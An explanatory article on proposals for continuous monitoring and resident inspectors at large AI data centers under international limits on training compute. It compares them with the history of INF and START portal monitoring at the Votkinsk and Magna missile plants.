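# Continuous portal monitoring and resident inspectors at large AI data centers

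## What continuous monitoring of a data center means

Continuous monitoring checks compliance with an agreement by having inspectors, instruments or both watch a site around the clock, rather than through short visits. The United States and the Soviet Union used it from 1988 at each other's missile plants; the Soviet plant was at Votkinsk. Since 2024 several researchers have proposed it for the large data centers where companies train artificial intelligence, as part of an international agreement that would cap the size of training runs. No such treaty is in force. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, places the international proposals at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence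 Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that favours a halt. They concede that the political will does not yet exist.

### Inside the building

An AI data center is a large hall full of specialised chips. People in the field usually state its capacity in "H100-equivalents", even when the chips are not made by Nvidia. Nvidia's H100 chip performs just under 10^15 arithmetic operations a second at 16-bit precision. Technicians mount the chips in servers, often eight to a server, and stack the servers in metal cabinets called racks. Fast cables join the chips into a cluster, a set that can work together on one computation. A much slower connection, the uplink, joins the building to the internet.

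Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so a larger power supply requires a larger cooling plant. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and fit in roughly 2,000 square metres, with cooling towers or water chillers that look out of place on a building that small. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts.

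Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centers above about 10 megawatts if nobody has deliberately concealed them, though they admit that the figure rests on a single open study. The largest data centers are therefore seldom hard to locate, but an outsider cannot see what their chips are computing.

### Training, inference and the counting of operations

The same chips do both training and inference. A model consists of billions of numbers called weights. In training, the chips run examples through the model, measure the error in its outputs, and adjust the weights to reduce it, repeating this for weeks or months. Each chip handles only a share of the work, so the chips must keep exchanging their corrections to the weights. In inference, the chips use the finished model to answer requests, and the weights don't change.

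Scher and colleagues point out that, with the methods of 2025, training needs far more bandwidth between chips than inference does. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference by wiring the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and an outside link that can carry text but not training corrections. Without some such restriction, a hall that serves customers and one that trains a new model can hold identical equipment.

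Agreements to limit AI training would count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The total for a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed each chip actually reaches and the length of the run. Scher and colleagues would prefer to cap what a model can do, but they settle on FLOP because a developer can calculate it in advance, while nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Recent advances have also come mainly from using more FLOP. They compare this approach to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Ansari gives a more practical reason for regulating computing power: large runs need physical facilities that use a lot of electricity, and governments can restrict access to the chips.

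The MIRI draft has two main thresholds:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a training run needs advance reporting, approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues chose the figure because hobbyists would not reach it by accident and models of that size have so far appeared innocuous.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft prohibits the run. They expect models below that level not to be dangerous with current algorithms, and they want a margin for better ones.

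A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the agreement. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the prohibition line of 10^24 FLOP in two years. At the same rate per chip, a site with 10,000 H100s would pass that line in about 28 hours.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the front of the field in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate the higher ceilings in other proposals, which are 10^25 FLOP for Al Ramiah and colleagues and 10^27 for Aguirre and for Miotti and colleagues. Including the draft's, the ceilings differ by up to a factor of 1,000 among people who broadly share the same worry, which suggests that little is known about how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

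A fixed FLOP threshold also becomes looser as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a run of 10^24 FLOP could in three years achieve what takes 27 times as much today. Their draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms and lets its technical body revise the thresholds. A cap on training also doesn't stop the owner of an existing dangerous model from using it, since that only requires inference.

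### Four kinds of inspection

Monitoring starts with an inventory. Under the MIRI draft, each state would have 120 days to register its chip clusters above a small size, listing the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors then compare the chips in the hall with the register. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which concerns US export controls rather than a treaty, describes how inspectors check serial numbers by eye, go through the inventory records, and compare both with what the company reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency. These checks are only as reliable as the records, and they can also fail through simple deception. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged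 conspiracy to smuggle chips to China, and one of the defendants is said to have posed during an inspection as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

Periodic visits repeat the chip count and can include other checks. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) say visitors might examine chip identifiers and activity logs, total computing power, signs of tampering, and records of large training runs. They cite the precedent of New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty, which provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. Serial numbers alone don't show what the chips have computed since the last visit. For visits to reveal an unauthorised training run, the paper says, the chips would probably have to keep activity logs, which requires an agreement about hardware.

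*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes lighter inspections to protect trade secrets. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring.

A challenge inspection begins with a suspicion and may target an undeclared building. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand one at short notice at any facility in any member state, which has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no member has ever done so. Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council must approve challenge inspections. Its founding members are the United States and China, and it generally decides by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection on its own soil.

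Continuous monitoring removes the gaps between visits. Wasil and colleagues describe inspectors who are "present at facilities at all times to catch any violations", such as tampering with hardware. A serious limit is that this monitoring applies only to declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping known chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under control, and finding hidden ones; permanent inspectors mainly serve the first. A state could train a forbidden model in an undiscovered building while inspectors at all its other sites found no violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats inspections for undeclared clusters and cameras at AI data centers as separate measures. It also raises an intermediate case, a hidden room inside a declared building.

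### At the gate or among the machines

Guards at the gate and inspectors inside the building can both count as continuous monitoring, but they find out different things.

Scher and Thiergart describe "perimeter and portal continuous monitoring" of a data center as an arrangement in which materials, especially chips, enter and leave through portals that both sides watch, to stop chips from disappearing. They think the fences and cameras that data centers already have would probably be enough, provided the inspecting side could help monitor them. They rate feasibility as high, with less than two years of preparation, whereas most of the other methods they list need years of research first.

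Watching the gate of a missile plant was largely effective because a banned missile was large and had to leave the factory to be useful. A prohibited training run at a data center uses chips that are already inside and permitted to be there, and it produces a file, so nothing has to be carried out through the gate.

Inspectors need access to the hall, or to measurements taken in it, to learn what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart distinguish cameras pointed at the chips, which show that nobody has removed, added or modified any, from sensors for the chips' power draw and network traffic, which they label as irrelevant to locating chips. Scher and colleagues similarly write in their notes on the arms control record that monitoring electricity, heat and network bandwidth from a data center's perimeter can yield "some clues", but that reasonable assurance would probably take some combination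 of cameras, mechanisms in the chips and inspectors in person.

A more recent idea is to apply portal monitoring to data, using the traffic that enters and leaves a data center to learn about activity inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a recorder on the uplink that would capture all of this traffic, reduce it to hashes (short codes that identify data without revealing it) and timestamp each one. On request, the operator would later have to show that the declared workloads correspond to the recorded traffic.

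### Who has proposed it

The wording of proposals for continuous monitoring has become firmer over time. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues wrote that an agreement "could also require" it at certain facilities, and thought it might suit chip factories too. Scher and Thiergart, both of MIRI but writing in their own names, discussed it in a report dated November 2024 and posted as a preprint in June 2025. They wrote that declared data centers might need continuous monitoring, meaning cameras on the chips and controls at the perimeter, if routine inspections were too infrequent to detect chips "being moved and used".

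The MIRI draft treaty of November 2025 would oblige parties to accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at declared clusters. A training run above 10^22 FLOP could not begin until American and Chinese inspectors, "physically present at the training facility", had approved it in writing. The draft still does not guarantee a permanent human presence, because in-person inspectors are one of the listed methods from which the treaty's technical body would choose.

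The argument for on-site inspectors depends heavily on the weakness of the alternatives. Scher and colleagues expect that chip owners could get around today's remote monitoring, which leaves a choice between using inspectors and switching the chips off until the technology matures. Estimates of how long that would take differ, though Scher and colleagues and Ansari both rely on a 2024 study by Aarne and colleagues. Ansari uses it to estimate 18 months to four years for development and another four years before secure chips are widespread, so inspectors would be needed as a stopgap for five and a half to eight years. Scher and colleagues allow two to five years for development but hope to shorten the second stage to one or two years by retrofitting existing chips.

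Most proposals from 2026 still include inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight schemes in July and found on-site inspectors in seven, although their table does not distinguish resident inspectors from visiting ones. This count overstates how widely people agree, because Aaron Scher is an author of two of the eight schemes and Peter Barnett contributed to both the paper by Wasil and colleagues and the MIRI draft. Koopmanschap and Barten start from ongoing physical access to the chips as part of a regime they consider technically sufficient, but they do not analyze legal, commercial or sovereignty objections.

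Scher suggests applying the idea to AI companies by placing full-time auditors inside selected high-risk organisations to detect forbidden research rather than forbidden training runs. His model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

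## How the gates at Votkinsk and Magna were watched

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and forbade both countries to build new ones. The ban on production was hard to check at the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, near the Urals, because the Soviet Union planned to keep assembling other missiles there.

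### Two missiles from one plant

Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, a two-stage missile that the treaty banned. In 1988 it was assembling the SS-25, a three-stage intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the official history that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, says the two missiles had physically similar first stages. Their canisters were similar in size and weight, and so were the railcars that carried them out of the plant. The missiles differed mainly above the first stage. The SS-20's second stage was its last and measured 2.87 metres, while the SS-25's measured 3.07 metres and had a third stage above it.

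A satellite could photograph the railcar but could not detect a 20-centimetre difference inside the canister it carried. Article XI of the treaty, reproduced in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INF Treaty Text* (1987), allowed each side to continuously monitor the gates of any plant where the other assembled a ballistic missile with a stage "outwardly similar" to a stage of a banned solid-fuel missile. Article VI allowed each side to keep producing one type of similar stage if it was not interchangeable with the banned one. The Soviet Union used this exception for the SS-25's first stage, so inspectors had to look at the second stage to tell the missiles apart.

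The Americans feared that the Soviets would sneak out an SS-20 inside the slightly larger SS-25, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Soviet negotiators in Geneva proposed letting the Americans use sensors and imaging devices at the gate to rule this out.

The United States had no comparable plant making a permitted missile that looked like a banned one. For reciprocity, the treaty instead let the Soviet Union monitor Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, a banned American missile, until June 1987, a year before the treaty took effect. The plant still produced other rocket motors. Both sides had the right to monitor for 13 years, but both would have lost it early if, after the second year, neither had assembled a look-alike missile for 12 consecutive months.

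### From the declaration to the signed record

The treaty's inspection protocol, in the copy held by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington security organisation, set the order of events at the gate. First, before any shipment large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile reached the gate, the host had to declare to the inspectors whether the shipment contained a missile or stage of at least that size and weight.

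The host had to keep an agreed fence around the site and designate one portal, with at most one rail line and one road, no more than 50 metres apart. Any vehicle that could hold a banned missile or its longest stage had to leave through the portal. The site could have at most two other exits, each with sensors, and aircraft could not land inside the fence except in an emergency. Votkinsk had a rail line and a road at its portal and no other exit. Magna had one road at its portal and two other exits.

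The protocol let inspectors at the portal first weigh and measure any departing vehicle, and those that were too small or too light needed no further inspection. An American delegation watched a test of rail scales at Votkinsk in the spring of 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, but weighing never became routine, and the two governments agreed to stop using weight as a test in a supplementary agreement of 21 December 1989. Under the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, also hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet staff at Votkinsk would instead open every railcar 14 metres or longer, and every road vehicle with a cargo section of that length, so that inspectors could look inside. Either side could end the arrangement on six months' notice and return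 to weighing, once both had agreed on the sensors.

The size limits at Magna were much smaller because inspectors were looking for a single rocket stage. In the first year, Soviet inspectors used a tape and a fixed measuring rod to check whether a cargo exceeded 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, the dimensions of the Pershing II's first stage. The memorandum reduced the length limit to 3.25 metres and kept the diameter limit the same. This made cargo up to 12 percent shorter than the banned stage subject to inspection, in case a stage had been slightly shortened.

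If the host had declared no missile in a large vehicle, the inspectors could examine the interior. When they found a container or covered object big enough to hide a missile, the host had to prove that there was none inside. Colonel George Connell, who alternated as the American commander at Votkinsk in the first year, told a reporter that "everything is suspect" and that it was "up to the Soviets to prove otherwise".

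If the host had declared a missile, the inspectors measured the canister from outside while Soviet escorts watched and certified the figures. The inspectors could also image the contents with CargoScan, an X-ray system the Americans built in its own building beside the track. A cable pulled the railcar through, and the equipment measured the length and diameter of the second stage. A difference of 20 centimetres is about 7 percent of that length, so detecting it does not require an especially precise instrument. When inspectors measured the banned missiles themselves, the memorandum accepted errors of just under 3 percent, or about 9 centimetres on a stage that long.

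Eight times a year, the Americans could choose a missile, have its canister opened and measure the missile's stages without removing it. The official history calls this right a deterrent, but random openings alone could miss a hidden SS-20. If, for illustration, the plant shipped 80 missiles a year, eight openings would have a one in ten chance of finding a single hidden SS-20. If ten of the 80 were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be about two in three. X-raying every missile avoids depending on which ones are chosen.

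Magna had no X-ray. Soviet inspectors there could look directly at every declared missile stage above the size limit and measure it, so the memorandum excluded imaging equipment from the site unless one side gave notice to end the arrangement. The X-ray at Votkinsk was in effect a substitute for opening every canister, since the Soviet Union would not accept more than eight openings a year.

One inspector and one escort signed each measurement at the time. Within three days of the end of each month, the inspection team leader gave the host a report in English and Russian with the number of declared missile shipments and the measurements of their canisters. The report also included any questions about doubtful objects that the escorts could not clear up on the spot, with any photographs. The host could add written comments, both sides signed, and each kept an original. Unsettled issues went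 to the two governments and then to the Special Verification Commission, a joint US–Soviet body that met in Geneva.

| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting side | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia |
| Why this plant | Assembled the SS-25, which resembled the banned SS-20 | Had made motors for the banned Pershing II |
| Perimeter | 4.7 km | About 3.2 km |
| Ways out | One portal with a rail line and a road | One portal with a road, and two other exits |
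| Size limit from December 1989 | 14.00 m long | 3.25 m long and 1.02 m in diameter |
| Check on a declared missile or stage | X-ray from March 1990, and up to eight canister openings a year | Direct view of every one above the size limit |

### People first, machines later

The first American team, 24 people under Colonel Douglas Englund, assembled at Votkinsk on 2 July 1988 and started work with almost no equipment. On their first day they began patrolling the 4.7-kilometre perimeter and checking everything that left by road or rail. A duty officer and three inspectors staffed the portal around the clock, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, and American policy was to work in pairs. The team's compound covered about a hectare and lay some 45 metres from the plant's main exit.

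The Soviet team reached Utah the same day and started work on 5 July, after the American national holiday. Its members worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals and walked the fence at random times. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the 75-hectare plant each week, and the inspectors observed or inspected every one that left. For the first months they did this by eye. The building for their monitoring center arrived by air from the Soviet Union in late July as four prefabricated modules, and they were working from it by mid-October.

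The treaty capped each team at 30, and most of the Americans were civilians. The On-Site Inspection Agency, which the US government had created in January 1988 to carry out the inspections, supplied the commander, his deputy and treaty specialists. By mid-September, 23 employees of the contractor Hughes Technical Services Company had joined them, including civil engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, data specialists, physician assistants and chefs.

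Everyone also took turns at the gate. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in February 1991, recalled that each inspector sat several 12-hour shifts a week in a small metal building full of monitoring equipment. Her recollection roughly fits the staffing, since keeping four people on duty at all hours takes 672 hours a week, or about 22 hours for each of 30 residents, on top of their other jobs. One gate with little traffic needed about seven residents for every person on watch.

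American inspectors and Soviet engineers spent the first autumn, winter and spring pouring foundations and laying cables for the monitoring instruments. By June 1989 the Americans had traffic lights, barrier gates, closed-circuit television, induction loops (wires under the road that detect a vehicle) and infrared profilers for road and rail traffic. CargoScan was still missing, and the US government did not regard its monitoring as fully operational until CargoScan worked.

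Much of the delay came from the host's right to check the equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, the Soviet Union had to approve CargoScan's technical documents and finish the buildings for it, then approve the equipment and operating procedures after American tests. Under the December 1989 memorandum, the inspecting side had to send an inventory of any monitoring equipment at least ten days before delivery, hand over drawings and manuals, and let the host examine the equipment and watch its installation, testing and operation. If either side established that a device could do something unconnected with the treaty, the device had to leave the country.

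The Americans had every CargoScan module on site by mid-November 1989. They installed the X-ray source in January 1990, tested the system and declared it ready, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. When regular use began at the end of March, they had been at the gate for almost 21 months with only external measurements and their eight openings a year to distinguish an SS-25 from an SS-20.

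### The railcars of March 1990

Soviet officials did not agree that CargoScan was ready. In late February 1990 they objected to how it stored data on magnetic tape, to the joint operating procedures and to the X-ray safety rules. Justin Lifflander, then an American inspector at the gate, wrote in The Moscow Times that they also did not know how a powerful X-ray would affect the missile's solid fuel and were wary of the design details it might reveal (*The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, 2015).

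Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American commander, answered the objections point by point and cited the treaty and the December memorandum as his authority to scan. The Soviet officials held that nobody could scan a missile until they too had accepted the system. Each side had some basis for its position, because the protocol gave the Americans a right to image missile canisters, but the memorandum also required them to discuss operating documents with the host before using those documents.

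On 1 March the Soviet side announced that a railcar carrying a missile was coming out. The inspectors measured it as usual and confirmed that it held a missile, and Peterson asked for a scan. The Soviet officials refused. The two sides agreed to move the railcar into a climate-controlled building inside the American portal compound, where the Americans watched it constantly for eight days while the two governments argued.

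Washington Post columnists later claimed that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on unarmed American technicians. Lifflander rejects this. He writes that two soldiers with rifles accompanied every missile but never pointed them at anyone, and that during the wait they put the rifles on the floor while people threw a foam football around. The delay put pressure on both sides. The Soviet Defense Ministry was going to fine the plant for late delivery, and the plant calculated that the fine had reached $27,000. In Washington, Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty were using the CargoScan delay as evidence that nobody could verify it.

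On the evening of 9 March, Soviet officials announced that they were taking the railcar out at once and that more would follow without imaging. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He ordered photographs and demanded one of the eight canister openings, and the Soviet officials agreed to the opening. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, so it appeared to be an SS-25. The railcar then left without being imaged.

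According to the Federation of American Scientists history, two more missile railcars left later the same day. The inspectors checked both by hand, but Soviet officials refused to let CargoScan image them despite American objections. In all, three missiles left without being X-rayed after the United States had declared CargoScan ready. There is good evidence that the first was a permitted missile, since people looked inside its canister. The history does not mention anyone opening the other two canisters, so the assurance about them was no better than for an ordinary shipment in the previous 20 months. Nothing in either account suggests that they were SS-20s.

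Secretary of State James Baker protested formally to Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister. The Americans still classed the affair as a treaty "ambiguity" rather than a violation, according to Lifflander. Each government sent experts to Votkinsk, led by George Look for the United States and Lev Kokurin for the Soviet Union. In five days they agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could do under the memorandum. The Soviets then accepted the system, and by the end of March it was imaging the missile railcars leaving the plant.

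Because the American inspectors lived at the gate, they knew within minutes that they had a problem, kept the railcar in sight for more than a week and could insist that it be opened before it left. But they had no power to stop the Soviet officials from moving the railcars. They could only photograph, record and object, and the two governments had to work out the remedy.

### Outside the fence

The resident inspectors at the gates of Votkinsk and Magna could not enter the plants, so they had to infer what happened inside from what came out. The treaty allowed no other inspectors at either site. Its short-notice inspections, up to 20 a year, covered missile bases and support facilities but not missile production facilities.

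Under the memorandum, inspectors had to announce a patrol of the fence in advance, and they could check only that the fence was intact and that nobody had moved objects over or through it. They could use only radios that worked on a single agreed frequency, and the host could examine the radios at any time. Under the protocol, when inspectors wanted a photograph of the facility, an escort took it with the inspectors' camera and each side kept a print. Inspectors could not interfere with work at the plant or unnecessarily delay it.

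The host had 20 days to reject anyone on the other side's list of proposed resident inspectors, according to the protocol text at the Federation of American Scientists, and it could have an inspector removed for breaking the rules. Off duty, inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site with the escort's permission, and only for leisure. Sanders described 30 people confined to the compound at Votkinsk who had to ask a day ahead to leave, were often refused, and always went out under escort. But inspectors' living quarters and papers had the same protection as a diplomat's.

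Much of this was enforced by reciprocity, because a restriction at one gate was likely to reappear at the other. Soviet officials at Votkinsk frequently raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, and when Englund and Connell returned to the United States, they often flew to Magna to hear about the problems there firsthand.

These rules left some gaps. The treaty banned producing SS-20s, but inspectors at the gate could not detect one that the plant assembled and kept indoors, although it would have been useless there. Inspectors at Votkinsk also had no right to open vehicles shorter than 14 metres, so workers could apparently have sent out a missile in small enough pieces. The Soviet Union would then have needed a second, unmonitored hall to assemble it.

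### No banned missile at either gate

The official history covers the first three years and reports no banned missile at either gate. In its account, monitoring developed as the negotiators had intended, with one major exception, the CargoScan dispute. INF monitoring stopped at both sites on 31 May 2001, when the 13 years of inspection rights ended. *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon successor to the On-Site Inspection Agency, gives that as the reason and mentions no violation. Americans stayed on at Votkinsk under START, a separate treaty on long-range missiles, but without the X-ray.

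From the end of March 1990, a complete SS-20 leaving Votkinsk by rail would have had to pass an X-ray measurement of its second stage, and it is hard to see how it could have done so unnoticed. Monitoring provided weaker assurance during the preceding 21 months.

It is also unclear how much the gate deterred secret production. The Soviet Union was destroying its SS-20s under inspection during the same years and eliminated the last declared one on 11 May 1991, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, a page on Atomic Archive, an educational site about nuclear history. A government that was giving up a whole class of missiles may have had little wish to secretly build more of them at the one plant where Americans were measuring the railcars.

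The United States later accused Russia of violating the treaty with a different kind of weapon, a ground-launched cruise missile. It raised concerns about Russia's compliance from 2013 and publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 in late 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia denied any breach. Gate monitoring had ended more than a decade before the United States raised these concerns. Even if it had been extended, it would not have covered a cruise missile factory, because Article XI allowed it only at plants that made ballistic missiles.

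## Continuous monitoring under START and why it ended

After INF monitoring stopped, Americans stayed at Votkinsk for another eight and a half years under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of July 1991. INF inspectors had looked for a banned missile, but START inspectors had to count missiles, because the treaty permitted mobile long-range missiles up to a limit.

### Counting permitted missiles

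Mobile missiles travel by road or rail, which makes them hard for satellites to find. START allowed each side 1,100 warheads on such missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), American analysts worried that the Soviet Union could secretly stockpile extra missiles and use them to reload its launchers in a war. The treaty therefore also limited each side to 250 mobile missiles kept off their launchers.

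To check these limits, the United States needed to know how many missiles the Soviet Union was making. Its satellites could not watch the assembly plants constantly, and the plants had so much traffic that analysts struggled to tell which vehicles carried missiles. Inspectors at the gate could count every missile that came out.

Each new mobile missile also carried a serial number, which the treaty called a unique identifier. Inspectors read it at the gate, and the two governments listed it in a shared database. Inspectors who later visited a missile base on short notice could check the numbers there against the list. An extra missile would have no listed number, so the Soviet Union could not keep undeclared missiles among declared ones without risking detection. Each side also had to announce when mobile missiles moved between bases and destroy retired missiles by agreed procedures.

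The chip registers described earlier rest on the same idea, that a count at one point is more useful if later visitors can recognise each item. But the gate count began only when START monitoring did, so it could not cover missiles the Soviet Union had already built. The Congressional Research Service concedes that the arrangement would not have stopped a determined effort to build and hide some extra missiles, but says it would have complicated the effort and raised the risk of detection.

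### Three sites, two of them staffed

START named three plants for continuous monitoring.

| | Votkinsk, Russia | Pavlograd, Ukraine | Promontory, Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side with the right to monitor | United States | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia |
| What the plant assembled | SS-25, later SS-27 | SS-24 | First stage of the Peacekeeper |
| Period of START monitoring | January 1995 to December 2009 | January to 31 May 1995 | Apparently none |

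Like the site at Magna, the American site existed for reciprocity. The United States never deployed a mobile long-range missile, but it agreed to treat its Peacekeeper missile as mobile to persuade the Soviet Union to accept inspectors at Soviet plants.

Monitoring at Pavlograd lasted less than five months before the United States and Ukraine agreed to stop. The end date suggests that the plant had already stopped production. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* explains that monitoring could continue until 31 May 1995 at any plant that had stopped making mobile missiles before 31 May 1994. After monitoring ended, Pavlograd was subject only to short-notice visits.

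Accounts differ on whether Russia ever had a monitoring post at Promontory. The Congressional Research Service writes that Russia "withdrew its presence" from the United States when production for the Peacekeeper ended. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which ran the American side of the monitoring, writes only that a Russian post "was to be located" at Promontory and that the right to establish one lapsed on 27 April 2001. The agency's account is more specific, and the Congressional Research Service may have been referring to the Russians at Magna, who left five weeks after that right lapsed.

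At Votkinsk the agency kept up to 30 people, including contractors, on rotations of three, six or 18 weeks. START called these residents "monitors" and reserved "inspectors" for short-term visitors. The *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* let each side keep a list of 300 approved monitors. A host could reject a proposed monitor for any reason, but could reject a proposed inspector only if that person had been indicted, convicted or previously expelled. The American analysis attributes the difference to counterintelligence concerns, because monitors stayed in the country longer and could move around more freely.

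### What monitors could do at the gate

The fence, single portal and two spare exits followed the INF model. START also allowed up to four pedestrian exits, each too narrow for a missile, and banned open tunnels and waterways across the strip around the fence.

After the CargoScan dispute showed the risk of leaving equipment to be approved on site, START's negotiators listed the permitted equipment in the treaty itself. Annex 9, the State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment*, lists items ranging from infrared beams and road sensors to floppy disk drives and the mounting shelf for a videocassette recorder. Monitors could put cameras at the gate, but both sides had to agree on each camera's fixed field of view. The Americans could also install motion-detecting video along the perimeter and devices to authenticate the data. The Soviet list included a sensor cable for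 the fence that would signal the location of any disturbance.

A list this detailed leaves less to argue about on site, but it goes out of date. The American list of 1991 specified monochrome television cameras, and both sides had to agree to anything not on it.

Annex 5, the State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, set out how monitors should handle each vehicle. At least 30 minutes before anything large enough to hold a mobile missile reached the portal, the host's escort had to declare whether it contained one. For declared missiles, the escort also had to give the number and type in writing.

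Monitors could look inside a vehicle carrying a declared missile, read the identifier on the launch canister, and measure the canister at points the escort chose. If the dimensions matched the declared type, the canister could leave. Monitors had no right to open it, whereas under INF they could have up to eight canisters opened a year.

If the escort declared that a large vehicle held no missile, he had to demonstrate this "to the satisfaction of monitors". He could choose the method, usually starting with the least intrusive, but had to continue until the question was settled. Monitors might measure the cargo space or weigh the vehicle. If it was big or heavy enough to hold a missile, they could look inside. If they found a closed container, the escort could let them measure it, open it, or take out the contents. For an allegedly empty launch canister, he had to remove at least one end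 cap, take out the contents, or have the canister imaged.

Annex 5 also partly addressed the risk that a plant might ship missiles in pieces. At plants that made mobile missiles with several warheads, monitors could check vehicles or containers up to five times a year for complete first-stage motors. This rule covered Pavlograd's ten-warhead SS-24 but not the single-warhead SS-25 at Votkinsk.

The two sides developed some procedures from experience. For example, railcars at a monitored plant sometimes had to leave through the portal just to turn around, which would have triggered an inspection each time. The two sides later agreed to exempt a railcar making this trip if two monitors accompanied it throughout and nobody unloaded it.

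### Why START did without the X-ray

Under START, Annex 5 kept X-ray imaging as an option for containers and canisters that the host had declared to hold no missile, but only the host could choose it. Monitors could not demand an X-ray of a declared missile, a right they had only under INF. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency therefore slightly overstates the difference when it writes that START, unlike INF, did not allow X-ray imaging.

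Neither the treaty text nor the official American analysis explains the change. The dispute of March 1990 may have made both governments wary of another, but the new purpose of the monitoring is probably enough to explain it. INF inspectors had to see inside a canister because a declared SS-25 might have been a banned SS-20. Under START, every declared missile counted against the host's limits, so a host had little to gain from declaring one falsely. A host that wanted to cheat would have gained more by shipping a missile without declaring it, and Annex 5 set its strictest rules for undeclared cargo.

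The *Article-by-Article Analysis* supports this reading. It discusses what would happen if a monitored plant began making a second missile of similar size that the limits on spare missiles did not cover. Inspectors would again have had to tell two similar missiles apart. The host would have had to give 180 days' notice, and both sides would have had to agree on extra checks. The analysis mentions imaging as a possible check.

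### The end of the post at Votkinsk

The American right to station inspectors at Votkinsk was due to expire with START on 5 December 2009. In November 2008, the George W. Bush administration offered Russia a follow-on agreement without continuous monitoring there, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011). The Obama administration then tried to restore the monitoring, but Russia refused, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010).

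In October 2009, negotiators in Geneva agreed on how to close the post. The text is in a US diplomatic cable published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, *Start Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva* (2009). The monitors had to write a last monthly report and leave Russia by the day the treaty expired. They had to remove their equipment or hand it over, and Russian experts could examine whatever they removed. They also had to return the buildings that the Soviet Union had built for them under INF, which the Americans had named after Roosevelt, Washington, Jefferson and Lincoln.

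The Americans shut down their operation in early December 2009, more than 21 years after the first team had arrived. The replacement treaty, New START, did not take effect until 5 February 2011, so for 14 months neither side had a treaty right to inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces.

### Forty-eight hours' notice

New START replaced the resident inspectors at Votkinsk with a requirement that Russia notify the United States at least 48 hours before a new missile left the plant, which gave the Americans time to point satellites at it. START had required serial numbers only for mobile missiles and the Peacekeeper, but New START required them for all the long-range missiles and heavy bombers it covered. The treaty's database had to show where each one was, and visiting inspectors could check the numbers at a base against it.

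New START allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year, down from 28 under START. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that little was lost, because ten of the 18 each combined two of the older kinds of inspection, and because only 35 Russian sites remained to inspect, compared with about 70 in the former Soviet Union under START.

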